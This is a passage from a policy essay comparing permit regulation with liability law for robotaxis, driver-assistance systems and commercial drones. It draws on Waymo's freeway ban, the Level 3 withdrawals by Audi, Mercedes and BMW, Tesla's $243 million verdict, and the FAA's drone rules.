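In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into stretches of freeway shut for construction. Seven more did so in the Bay Area on a single day in May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo took its cars off freeways on May 19, EVwire reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis and pulls them from highways*. That was the day after the Bay Area incidents, but about six weeks after the first ones in Phoenix. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,871 vehicles in June and resumed freeway driving at the end of July.

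The repair didn't work. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to get past police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On November 11, the California motor vehicle department changed Waymo's permit to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the restriction would last until Waymo showed that it had fixed the problem.

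The department has no power outside California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). California's permit rule therefore changed the service in four states.

A lawsuit could hardly have barred Waymo from California's freeways, as the state did. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Without injury or damage, there is normally nothing to sue for, however dangerous the behaviour.

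Average safety figures would have missed the problem too. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo had 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, while driving 18% more miles. Its collision rate per mile was the lowest in the seven quarters with comparable figures. An insurer setting premiums by claims would probably have considered Waymo a good risk a few weeks before the state banned it from freeways.

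Waymo also lost business by staying off freeways. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13% below their April peak, before reaching a record in September. Hubbard thinks the pause lines up with the dip, though a slow summer could account for some of it. The loss began immediately, without a court having to decide who was at fault.

Regulators were much less effective with school buses. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is loading children, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees recalls, opened an inquiry on October 17, 2025, after an incident in Georgia. Waymo updated its software by November 17, but Austin's school district reported five more violations that month and wanted the company to keep its cars away from schools during arrival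 and dismissal, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. By that month, the school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

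In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had worked. Most of the school bus violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB is also investigating, but it can only make recommendations, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

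The difference may be partly due to who had authority over Waymo. California could change the company's permit in an afternoon. Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, so Austin could not do the same, and the school district could only make requests.

| Known fault | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's fatal crash, March 2018 | Arizona suspends testing | 8 days |
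| Uber's fatal crash, March 2018 | Settlement with the family | 11 days |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | California suspends driverless permits | 22 days |
| Waymo cars pass school buses | Software update, counted from the start of the federal inquiry | 31 days, but violations continued |
| Waymo cars enter freeway work zones, April 2026 | Waymo leaves freeways | About 6 weeks |
| Waymo cars enter work zones again, November 2026 | California bans them from freeways | 6 days |
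| Tesla's Key Largo crash, April 2019 | Jury verdict | More than 6 years |

The last row isn't typical of lawsuits. Most settle, and a settlement can be very fast, as Uber's was. But a quick settlement pays one family, usually on confidential terms, and doesn't oblige the company to change anything.

The table also understates the effect of liability. Lawsuits are slow, but the threat of one exists from the first day a car is on the road, and it may have been part of the reason Waymo left freeways in May before any regulator forced it to. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that decision came from fear of lawsuits and how much from fear of regulators, bad publicity or hurting someone. A fast response also isn't always effective. Waymo returned to the freeways at the end of July with a fix that failed within about three months, and nobody had to prove in advance that it worked.

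### How much liability delayed or moved these cars

Any delay to driverless taxis visible in the launch dates follows permits more closely than liability law. California's utilities commission didn't let Waymo charge for driverless rides there until August 2023, nearly three years after the Arizona launch, though harder driving in San Francisco may explain much of that gap. The link to permits is clearer in San Diego, where service opened about two weeks after the commission approved Waymo's expansion in mid-August 2026. But Waymo opened in Denver and Tampa on the same day, which suggests that it had its own schedule.

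Permits clearly moved some activity, as Uber's trucks and Tesla's two services show. For Waymo, any shift didn't last, since California first followed Arizona but later had four times as many cars. If companies had gone to Arizona mainly for its injury law, they would have had no reason to return, because California's law did not become more favorable to them.

The order of launches also goes against the economic models, which predict that rich companies that can't pass on their losses will wait longest when the law is unsettled. Alphabet is one of the richest companies, and its subsidiary Waymo had no car owners to share the blame with, yet Waymo launched first and grew largest. Perhaps it expected so few crashes that it could afford even a harsh liability rule, and its claims record so far would support that. Fear of losing the market to a rival such as Cruise may also have outweighed the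 value of waiting.

The launch record leaves out products that companies dropped. Waymo might have grown faster if courts had settled the law in 2016, but four services are too few to test this statistically. The launches also provide little evidence about cars that people own, since all four companies kept their vehicles and sold rides. If liability pushed the industry to run taxis rather than sell cars, the taxis' launch dates and locations wouldn't reveal it.

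## Driver assistance, eyes-off driving and who pays for a crash

Robotaxi companies own their cars and have no driver to share the blame for a crash. When a carmaker sells to the public, drivers will usually take most of the blame if the carmaker tells them to keep watching the road, but much of that blame moves to the carmaker if they are allowed to look away. The carmaker's choice between the two is a good place to look for a shift in a product's form and in who bears the loss.

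### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

A driver using a Level 2 system must watch the road throughout, and one who hits something has usually failed to do so. A driver using a Level 3 system may read or watch a film until the car signals them to take over. If the car hits a stopped truck without giving that signal, the driver has not been careless, and the injured person will seek compensation from the owner's insurer or the manufacturer.

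Liability for a crash does not depend only on the car's automation level, which is an engineering definition. Market analysts at S&P Global treat the manufacturer as liable at Level 3 and above, but a jury can make the manufacturer pay at Level 2, as happened to Tesla, and a Level 3 driver can be at fault for ignoring a request to take over. Suppose a car detects roadworks, prompts its driver to take the wheel and crashes four seconds later. The driver will argue that four seconds was too short, and the manufacturer will argue that an alert driver would have managed. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, said that Level 3 makes it difficult for people to answer the question "Am I driving or riding?" (Lindland, 2020, *Audi Traffic Jam Pilot Level 3 Driving Assistance Tech Delayed*).

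Level 3 cars also cost more to build. No one is ready to take the wheel immediately, so the car needs backup steering, braking and power, as WardsAuto explains. A company that stays at Level 2 therefore saves on hardware as well as liability, so its choice alone doesn't show which mattered more.

### Audi's traffic-jam system

In 2017, Audi presented Traffic Jam Pilot for the A8, its flagship sedan. The system would drive the car in slow traffic on divided highways, at up to 37 miles per hour, while the driver did something else. Germany had just passed a law permitting this, and Audi expected to be the first company to sell a Level 3 car to private buyers.

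Audi accepted liability from the start. Thorsten Leonhardt, who ran its early development of automated driving, said in CarAdvice's *Audi to take full responsibility in event of autonomous vehicle crash* that the driver's insurer would compensate the victims and Audi would then repay the insurer. The promise applied only if the system was driving and the customer had used it as intended. A device in the car would record when the system was on and what its sensors detected, so Audi could check a driver's account.

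Audi never switched the system on for customers. In April 2020, its development chief, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, said that the current A8 would not get it, according to Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020). He said the obstacle was type approval, the certification a car design needs before it can go on sale in Europe. Regulators meeting in Geneva under the United Nations had not agreed on how to approve Level 3 systems, so Audi could not get one certified "anywhere in the world". An updated A8 was due in 2021, and Audi said it had too little time to make the system comply.

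Lindland, citing Automotive News Europe, reports that Audi's own lawyers had also warned executives that the manufacturer would be legally responsible at Level 3 even if the system were "99.9% safe". Lindland adds that Audi turned its attention to Level 2 partly because of liability.

In June 2020, two months after Audi gave up, the UN forum adopted its first approval rule for Level 3. Mercedes won German approval under that rule in December 2021 and began selling its system, Drive Pilot, in 2022, although German liability law had not become more favorable to manufacturers in the meantime. The lack of type approval had been holding back Level 3 for every carmaker in Europe, and once approval was available, liability didn't stop Mercedes.

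Liability may still have weighed on Audi. But the lawyers considered the law settled and warned executives that Audi would have to pay. Audi had also accepted that responsibility in 2017, so the warning doesn't explain why the company changed course three years later.

In a fuller statement, published in Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020), Audi also mentioned development costs, the remaining life of the A8 model, the share of buyers likely to order the system and the expected demand in each country. The wait for approval made the first two worse, because each year of delay left fewer A8s to spread the development costs over.

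### Mercedes and BMW return to supervised driving

Mercedes brought Drive Pilot to the United States in late 2023. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 followed in Germany in March 2024. BMW Group (2023) had promoted it as taking over driving completely, even in the dark. In early 2026, both companies dropped Level 3 from the updated versions of their largest sedans and offered supervised systems instead. The driver remains fully responsible with these systems, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

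| System | May the driver look away? | Where it works | Top speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, U.S. version | Yes | Some highways in California and Nevada | 40 mph | $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Yes | German motorways | 37 mph | About €6,000 |
| BMW's supervised system in the iX3 | No | Motorways, with some functions in cities | 81 mph | €1,450 |

Both companies blamed weak sales and limited usefulness. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said demand was not at a stage "where we could be profitable", BMWBlog reported. Tobias Mueller, a Mercedes spokesman, said the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit to customers and that a better one would arrive within two or three years, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that certifying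 Level 3 state by state in the United States was difficult.

The demand explanation is believable given what the products offered. BMW's Level 3 system did not work in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C, and it cost about four times as much as BMW's supervised system, which works at more than twice the speed. The American version of Drive Pilot needed daylight, good weather and clear lane markings.

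Supervised systems are also easier to get approved. BMW's approval lets it sell its supervised system in 60 countries, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). For Level 3, the UN forum has raised the permitted speed to 81 miles per hour, but each country must write the rule into its own law. Only a few, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have done so, according to S&P Global.

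The liability explanation comes from commentators. S&P Global lists liability first among the reasons for the move to supervised systems, ahead of cost, low usefulness and slow regulators. Neither company cited liability in explaining its withdrawal, but this is weak evidence that it played no part, since a carmaker would be unlikely to admit that it feared liability for its own system. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) also doubts BMW's account, but because of the problem of handing control back to a distracted driver, which it calls "managed rather than solved".

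The companies' actions are more useful evidence than their statements. At the end of 2024, Mercedes raised Drive Pilot's top speed in Germany to 59 miles per hour, which increased the damage it might have to pay for. It is now developing a Level 3 system that will work at 81 miles per hour, and BMW says it will offer Level 3 again when it can make money from it. Companies trying to escape liability would be unlikely to make these choices.

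Liability for ordinary crashes is also a weak explanation because the likely bill is small. By the figures in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, an ordinary American car causes about $2,900 of accident damage a year. If Drive Pilot drove 5% of a car's miles and crashed as often as a person, Mercedes would owe about $145 a year per car, compared with the $2,500 fee. Most of those miles would be in slow traffic, where crashes do less damage.

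A rare, enormous verdict is a greater worry for a product with few customers. Suppose 10,000 people paid the fee, bringing in $25 million a year. An award as large as the $243 million Key Largo verdict would use up almost ten years of that income. If Tesla spread the same amount over 3.2 million vehicles, the number in one current federal investigation of its driver-assistance software, it would cost only about $76 a car. Level 3 never had the large sales that make an uncertain liability easier to bear.

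Liability may also have indirectly caused some of the weak demand. A manufacturer that must pay for every mistake has a reason to switch the system off in rain, which makes it less useful to buyers. But regulators set the limit that probably put off the most buyers, a cap of 37 miles per hour on Level 3 in the first UN rule.

General Motors, by contrast, will introduce eyes-off driving on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV, and later extend it to its large SUVs and light-duty pickups, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026). Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) notes that these pickups and SUVs are the company's best-selling and most profitable vehicles. General Motors announced the Escalade system in October 2025, less than three months after the Key Largo verdict,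 and added the other vehicles a year later. It hasn't yet sold a car with the system, and Audi's example shows that an announcement doesn't guarantee a launch.

### Tesla and the attentive driver

Tesla sold supervised driving on a far larger scale than any company sold Level 3, and it said the driver was responsible. Each time the steering feature starts, the car displays an instruction to keep hands on the wheel, and the manual contains several pages of warnings.

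Tesla's advertising gave a different impression. Before George McGee bought his Model S, a Tesla commercial claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2017, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, there was no evidence that McGee saw or heard either statement, and he didn't think Musk's claims had affected his purchase. But a Tesla survey in Germany found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

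Economic models predict that companies will shift losses most easily onto buyers who underestimate the risk. A driver who mistakes a Level 2 car for something close to Level 3 may pay extra for it and still be legally responsible for watching the road.

McGee's car could not reliably stop at signs or traffic lights, and he knew it. A system like that couldn't have been Level 3 under any liability law, so the Level 2 label doesn't show that Tesla was trying to avoid liability. Tesla could, however, choose where Autopilot would run and how closely the car would check on the driver.

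For years, Tesla succeeded in court by blaming the driver. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The Key Largo case was the first such case in which the victim was outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The driver's mistakes could reduce Tesla's share of the blame, but nobody could hold them against the victims.

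### The verdict on appeal

Of the $243 million that the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay in August 2025, about $43 million was compensation, Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million, and the rest was punitive damages. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, which would have removed the uncertainty in this case. On those two numbers alone, refusing made sense only if Tesla thought the chance of such a verdict was below about one in four. Tesla may also have wanted to discourage other people from suing.

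Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20, 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla in the case, lists the appeal as pending.

Punitive damages are the least predictable part of this law. In February 2025, a Florida state appeals court ruled them out in another suit over a fatal 2019 Tesla crash. The driver's widow had failed to show that Tesla probably knew its system would cause death or serious injury, according to Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. Less than six months later, the Miami jury awarded $200 million in punitive damages over another 2019 Florida crash. The evidence in the two cases differed, but a lawyer advising a carmaker in 2025 could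 have defended a very wide range of estimates of its exposure.

On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which they say is the cap in Florida law. That would make the punitive award about $128 million and Tesla's total about $170 million. They argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. The Washington Legal Foundation goes further in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

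The U.S. Chamber of Commerce concentrates on the design. The plaintiffs said that the Model S lacked three features:

- software limits on where Autopilot would run
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The Chamber replies that none of these was standard in 2019, and that the braking feature might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there and get hit from behind. The braking point is fair, since every automatic brake has to trade missed hazards against false alarms. The argument about limits on where the system runs is weaker, because the plaintiffs said Cadillac already had them, and a feature can be rare in an industry because most companies haven't bothered to add it.

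The Chamber's forecast that manufacturers will drop new features didn't come true in the first 15 months after the verdict. Mercedes and BMW have since expanded supervised driving, the kind of product the jury punished Tesla over, and BMW planned to bring its new system to the United States in the summer of 2026. General Motors plans to take on more responsibility than Level 2 requires. Perhaps carmakers expect Tesla to win its appeal, or think their own systems would look better to a jury.

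The appeals court could also uphold Tesla's liability, explain what a Level 2 system must do and cut the punitive award. Such a moderate defeat could test the economic models, though imperfectly, because a federal court's reading of Florida law doesn't bind Florida's own courts.

### Florida's failed bill

Tom Leek, a Republican state senator, proposed settling the question in the manufacturers' favour. The stated aim of Leek's *SB 1616* (2026) was "reasonable certainty in the allocation of liability". The bill would have protected makers of any system at Level 2 or above from claims over its design, warnings or performance, unless the injured person had clear and convincing evidence of one of four things:

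- a known manufacturing defect in a hardware component
- a breach of a federal safety standard for such systems
- use outside the conditions the system was designed for, but not for Level 1 or Level 2 cars
- fraud, or deliberate concealment of a known and dangerous defect

If this had been the law in Key Largo, Tesla would probably have owed nothing unless the victims could prove fraud or concealment. The third exception would not have helped them because Autopilot is Level 2, so they would have lost their argument that Tesla should have kept it off unsuitable roads.

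Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself within its intended conditions while its driver watches a film, as the manufacturer allows, and a software mistake injures a cyclist. The driver hasn't been careless, and the bill would have protected the manufacturer, so the cyclist might have recovered only from the owner's insurance, if at all. The bill would have reduced doubt about liability mainly by reducing what manufacturers owe. If launches had followed, it would have been impossible to tell from them whether manufacturers were responding to the greater certainty or to the lower liability.

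The bill died on March 13, 2026, in the Judiciary Committee, the first of three committees that had to consider it, according to the Florida Senate's record of *SB 1616* (2026). Leek can file it again, and Electrek reports that one of Tesla's lobbying firms in Florida recently began working on liability for driver-assistance systems. Tesla evidently wants the law changed, but it has kept selling its supervised systems in Florida under the current law.

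### What made Tesla change its cars and its marketing

Tesla has changed the design and marketing of its systems since people began suing over them, but the most visible changes followed pressure from regulators.

After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check drivers' attention. Tesla, one of the six, did not respond, and the NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations.

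NHTSA, which can order recalls, found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings and suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert, thought this would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash because McGee's many lapses would have locked him out of Autopilot, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. But Tesla did not limit Autopilot to suitable roads. NHTSA later counted 20 crashes after the recall and opened another investigation.

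Benavides Leon's family sued in April 2021, more than two years before the recall, so the suit may have added to the pressure for it. NHTSA's influence on the suit is easier to trace, because the plaintiffs used the agency's findings as evidence against Tesla. Electrek reports that during the lawsuit an outside expert retrieved crash data that Tesla had denied having, and that in October 2025 Judge Bloom penalised the company for "willful" violations.

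The change in marketing has a clearer cause, which is California's threat to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. In December 2025, an administrative judge ruled on the state's complaint that Tesla exaggerated what its cars could do, and the motor vehicle department prepared to suspend the licence for 30 days. By February 17, 2026, Tesla had stopped using the Autopilot name in California and made clear that "Full Self-Driving" needs supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on February 20.

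The name change applied in California, where the state was threatening Tesla's sales. The Miami jury had punished Tesla six months earlier, which could have made the company more willing to give way, but that verdict came from Florida. Private suits over the marketing are moving more slowly. In October 2026, buyers were still asking a federal appeals court to let them sue as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

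### Whether supervised systems are more dangerous

Carmakers sold too few cars with Level 3 systems, and the replacement systems are too new, for crash records to show whether the change made the roads less safe. The answer depends on which miles are compared.

Supervised and Level 3 systems can both drive in a motorway traffic jam. The supervised car has the advantage if its driver is watching, because a person can catch the software's mistakes. If the driver isn't watching, it has neither an alert human nor a Level 3 car's backup steering and brakes. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA examined, drivers often braked or steered late or not at all. BMW's new system may do better because a camera checks the driver's attention, a feature the plaintiffs said McGee's Tesla should have had.

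Most of the miles that supervised systems add are at higher speeds or in cities, where the German Level 3 systems never ran and the alternative is a person driving without help. A car at 81 miles per hour has almost five times the kinetic energy it has at 37, so mistakes at the higher speed do more harm, but people make them too. The plaintiffs' experts in the Key Largo case accepted that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign when driving without it.

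A driver can also override a supervised system and defeat its safeguards. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The manufacturer's incentives also differ. BMW could expect to pay for mistakes its Level 3 system made while driving, and the system did not work in rain, though approval rules and sensor limits may explain much of that caution. Tesla could expect drivers to bear most of the cost of Autopilot's mistakes, and it let them use the system on roads its own manual ruled out.

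## Commercial drones

American drone companies faced a strict permit rule and unsettled liability at the same time. Over about ten years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) loosened the permit rule in steps, while it stayed unclear what an operator might owe for flying over someone's garden. How companies responded to each step helps show whether the permit rule or the unsettled liability was holding them back.

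### What the law left open

In 2018, Congress told GAO, its investigative agency, to study drone law. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) describes open questions about trespass, privacy and the division of power between the federal government and the states.

Two competing trespass rules could apply to drones. Under the ordinary rule, an object that enters the air just above someone's land without permission is a trespass, even if it does no harm. Courts have treated telephone wires and gunshots this way. Under the rule for aircraft, a flight is a trespass only if it enters the "immediate reaches" of the air above the land and also interferes substantially with the owner's use of it. Drone companies favoured the aircraft rule because Congress classifies drones as aircraft for safety purposes. Several property lawyers responded that a small drone at roof height is more like a kite.

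If a delivery drone crosses a back garden once at 100 feet and nobody notices, the flight is probably a trespass under the ordinary rule but almost certainly not under the aircraft rule. The aircraft rule is also vague about height. The standard legal commentary treats a flight at 500 feet as outside the immediate reaches and one at 50 feet as inside them, and leaves 150 feet to be argued case by case.

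Most drones carry cameras, and it was unclear how well older laws covered the privacy issues this raised. By 2019, 46 states had adopted some kind of drone measure, and privacy was one of the most common subjects.

Officials also disagreed about who could make the rules. The Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, told GAO that federal power over drones starts at "the blades of grass", while states claimed their usual power over property and privacy. One federal court struck down a city's near-total ban on drones because it conflicted with FAA rules. Another doubted that Congress or the FAA could regulate every low flight over private land, and a third said it had no authority to decide the property and privacy questions.

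The department warned that a "hodge-podge" of federal and state rules could discourage investment in commercial drones. The warning resembled the one about driverless cars.

### A clear rule that the industry fought

The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, writes model laws for state legislatures to adopt. In late 2017 it set up a committee on drones, which published nine drafts between March 2018 and June 2019, according to GAO.

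The first four drafts would have made it a trespass to fly a drone over private land without permission below a fixed height, whether or not the flight did any harm. The height was 100 feet in some drafts and 200 in others, measured above the land and any buildings on it. The 2018 draft also let people sue when someone used a drone to record their private acts in a highly offensive way, as CFR's *The Drone Revolution Shakes Up Tort Law* explains.

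Amazon, the drone maker DJI, the railway BNSF and several trade groups signed a letter against the draft. They argued that aviation was a federal matter and that the committee had misread the Supreme Court's *Causby* ruling on airspace. One industry representative said that people on the ground can't tell 100 feet from 200. Lawyers for the FAA and the Department of Transportation objected too.

Andrew Elefant, policy director at the drone software company Kittyhawk, wrote that businesses need "some regulatory certainty" before they invest in drones. But Elefant (2018), in *The Uniform Law Commission is Uniting the Drone Industry*, opposed the draft and said real certainty would come from a federal law overriding the states. Jason Snead of the Heritage Foundation, who supported the fixed line, told the commission that an industry representative had reportedly answered "zero" when asked what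 height would be acceptable.

In early 2019 the committee switched to a version of the aircraft rule. A landowner would have to show substantial interference, and a court would weigh 12 factors, such as the drone's height, its purpose and how often it flew, plus anything else that seemed relevant. This test left outcomes very uncertain, but the industry supported it. In a June 2019 joint letter published by Aloft (2019), formerly Kittyhawk, the signatories praised the draft for leaving disputes to courts "on a case-by-case basis". They also said they would withdraw their support if the commission brought back any presumption based on height.

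One such proposal, which had just failed, would have presumed a trespass whenever a drone flew lower than the tallest structure on a property. *Game of Drones* (2019), an article on the law firm Wiley Rein's website, objects that operators would need to know the height of the tallest building on every property they crossed, and that no accessible database was likely to list those heights.

Property lawyers then objected, and the American Bar Association's real estate section called the 12 factors an "unworkable balancing test". The commission withdrew the draft in July 2019 and suspended the project in January 2020.

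The industry's position makes sense if it cared more about the size of its liability than about having it clearly defined. A landowner who proves trespass can often get a court order to stop it, so under a fixed line one landowner's refusal could have blocked a route. Under the 12 factors, an annoyed neighbour would have to sue, prove substantial interference and probably collect little. What happened here doesn't fit Baker and Raskolnikov's theory that large companies will accept worse rules to get clear ones.

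Drone delivery could have continued under the 200-foot line. With permission at both ends, a drone could have climbed above its own depot, crossed the neighbourhood at 300 feet and come down over the customer's garden. It would have used more battery and had less room below the FAA's 400-foot ceiling. Using a camera drone to inspect a roof close to a property line would have been harder. The draft would probably have changed drone routes and designs more than it reduced the number of flights, but no state adopted it, so this was never tested. If one had, economists could have watched what companies did after a clear legal defeat, which is evidence they lack for cars and medical devices.

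Wanting uniform rules is still reasonable. A company flying drones in 20 states faces up to 20 versions of trespass law. Federal law could have replaced them with one, but it would also have removed much of the companies' potential liability.

### Ten years of loosening permits

Before 2014, the FAA barred nearly all commercial drone flights. In September 2014 it began granting exemptions to individual companies, starting with film producers, and by the summer of 2016 it had granted more than 5,000.

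Part 107, the first general rule for commercial drones, took effect in August 2016. A licensed pilot could fly a drone weighing under 55 pounds without individual approval if it stayed below 400 feet and within the pilot's sight. Flying at night, over bystanders or out of sight required a waiver.

Delivery companies needed more than that, because a pilot who must keep a drone in view can't send it across town. Starting in 2019, the FAA certified some of them as air carriers, as it does small charter airlines, and granted exemptions and waivers. That October, three months after the commission withdrew its draft, Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, began delivering to homes in Christiansburg, Virginia. The Los Angeles Times' *What if a delivery drone falls on your head?* (2019) noted that nobody knew whether flying over a neighbour's house was trespassing, or who would be at fault if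 a drone fell on someone.

Part 108 is meant to replace case-by-case approval of longer flights with a general system. The FAA proposed it in August 2025, almost a year after Congress's deadline. President Trump had ordered in June 2025 that the final rule be ready by February 1, 2026, and the FAA missed that deadline too. It sent the final version to the White House for review on July 10 (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). The rule was still there on December 3, four days before another congressional deadline (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

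The delay was more about right of way than about who pays for accidents. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position would have to give way to a drone in some areas. More than half of about 3,100 substantive comments dealt with this, according to the news site DroneXL, and pilots' groups strongly objected. Right of way affects liability, because a court will usually blame whoever should have given way, but the regulator would settle it as part of the permit rule.

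### What happened after each step

| Change in permits | What companies did while trespass law stayed open |
|---|---|
| Individual exemptions, from September 2014 | Thousands of businesses got permission within two years |
| Part 107, August 2016 | The commercial fleet grew from about 42,000 drones at the end of 2016 to roughly 390,000 in 2019 |
| Air carrier certificates, from 2019 | Home delivery began in October 2019; Walmart neared 2 million drone deliveries by August 2026 |
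| Part 108, not yet final | Delivery companies are expanding under individual approvals |

Growth after Part 107 is weak evidence about liability. Many common uses in 2018, such as property photography and industrial inspection, often let a drone stay above land whose owner had hired the pilot, so trespass was hardly an issue. Drones were also getting better and cheaper.

Delivery is a better test because drones have to cross strangers' land. Companies launched when the FAA let them or soon after, and their deliveries have since grown a lot. Sataua (2026), in *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars*, reports that Walmart had announced its millionth drone delivery only in May. Amazon planned to expand from 11 sites to nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Drones had carried hundreds of thousands of Amazon packages in 2026, less than 5% of what the company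 delivers in the United States in a single typical day.

Amazon's drone program faced obstacles besides permits. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, predicted in 2013 that drone deliveries might be four or five years away. In August 2020 the FAA gave Amazon a certificate and exemptions to fly within a test range, but customers didn't get deliveries until late 2022. Sataua blames the program's slow progress on regulatory hurdles, technical setbacks and noise complaints.

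However, permits may have reduced the liability that companies expected. Some in the industry told GAO that federal law overrides at least some trespass claims against drones, much as FDA approval shields some medical devices from lawsuits. Troy Rule, a professor of property law, complained in Fortune (2022) that Amazon, UPS and Wing were relying on FAA certificates while disregarding landowners' right to keep drones out. If the companies believed a certificate would protect them in court, then in their eyes the FAA was easing both the permit requirements and the liability risk. No court had confirmed that belief when GAO reported, so companies were still launching without knowing whether they would be liable.

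### Tests and services abroad

Permits also explain why some companies went abroad. In July 2014, Amazon asked the FAA to let it test drones outdoors near Seattle, over isolated land it controlled. No neighbours lived below who could sue for trespass, but Amazon still couldn't fly without the FAA's permission. That December, it told the FAA that it would have to move more of its research to other countries. The FAA approved a test drone in March 2015, but by then Amazon had moved on to a newer design. That month, Amazon executive Paul Misener told a Senate committee that the company had waited no more than a month or two to start testing in any other country.

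Amazon was already testing in British Columbia, close to the American border. In 2016 Britain's aviation regulator agreed to let it try flights beyond the pilot's sight, and in December Amazon made its first delivery to a customer, near Cambridge. Permit rules caused both this shift abroad and Uber's move to Arizona that same month.

Zipline, a California company, began delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016. It went there more because of need than because of any law. Rwanda's hills and poor roads made ordinary deliveries slow, blood spoils quickly, and the government was both the customer and the authority that could approve the flights. In the United States, Part 107, then two months old, prohibited such flights without a waiver. Zipline started flying medical supplies in North Carolina in 2020, after the FAA granted it a waiver, and now delivers in Dallas, Houston, Cleveland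 and northwest Arkansas.

### Strict liability for damage on the ground

Some countries settled drone liability inadvertently, through laws they wrote for ordinary aircraft. Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982 rules out trespass claims over flights at a reasonable height. In exchange, the owner must pay for damage the aircraft causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. It is unclear whether 100 feet is a reasonable height for a drone, but the British rule is still clearer than American law. Australia has also held aircraft operators strictly liable for such damage since 1999, and lawyers generally read its law as covering commercial drones.

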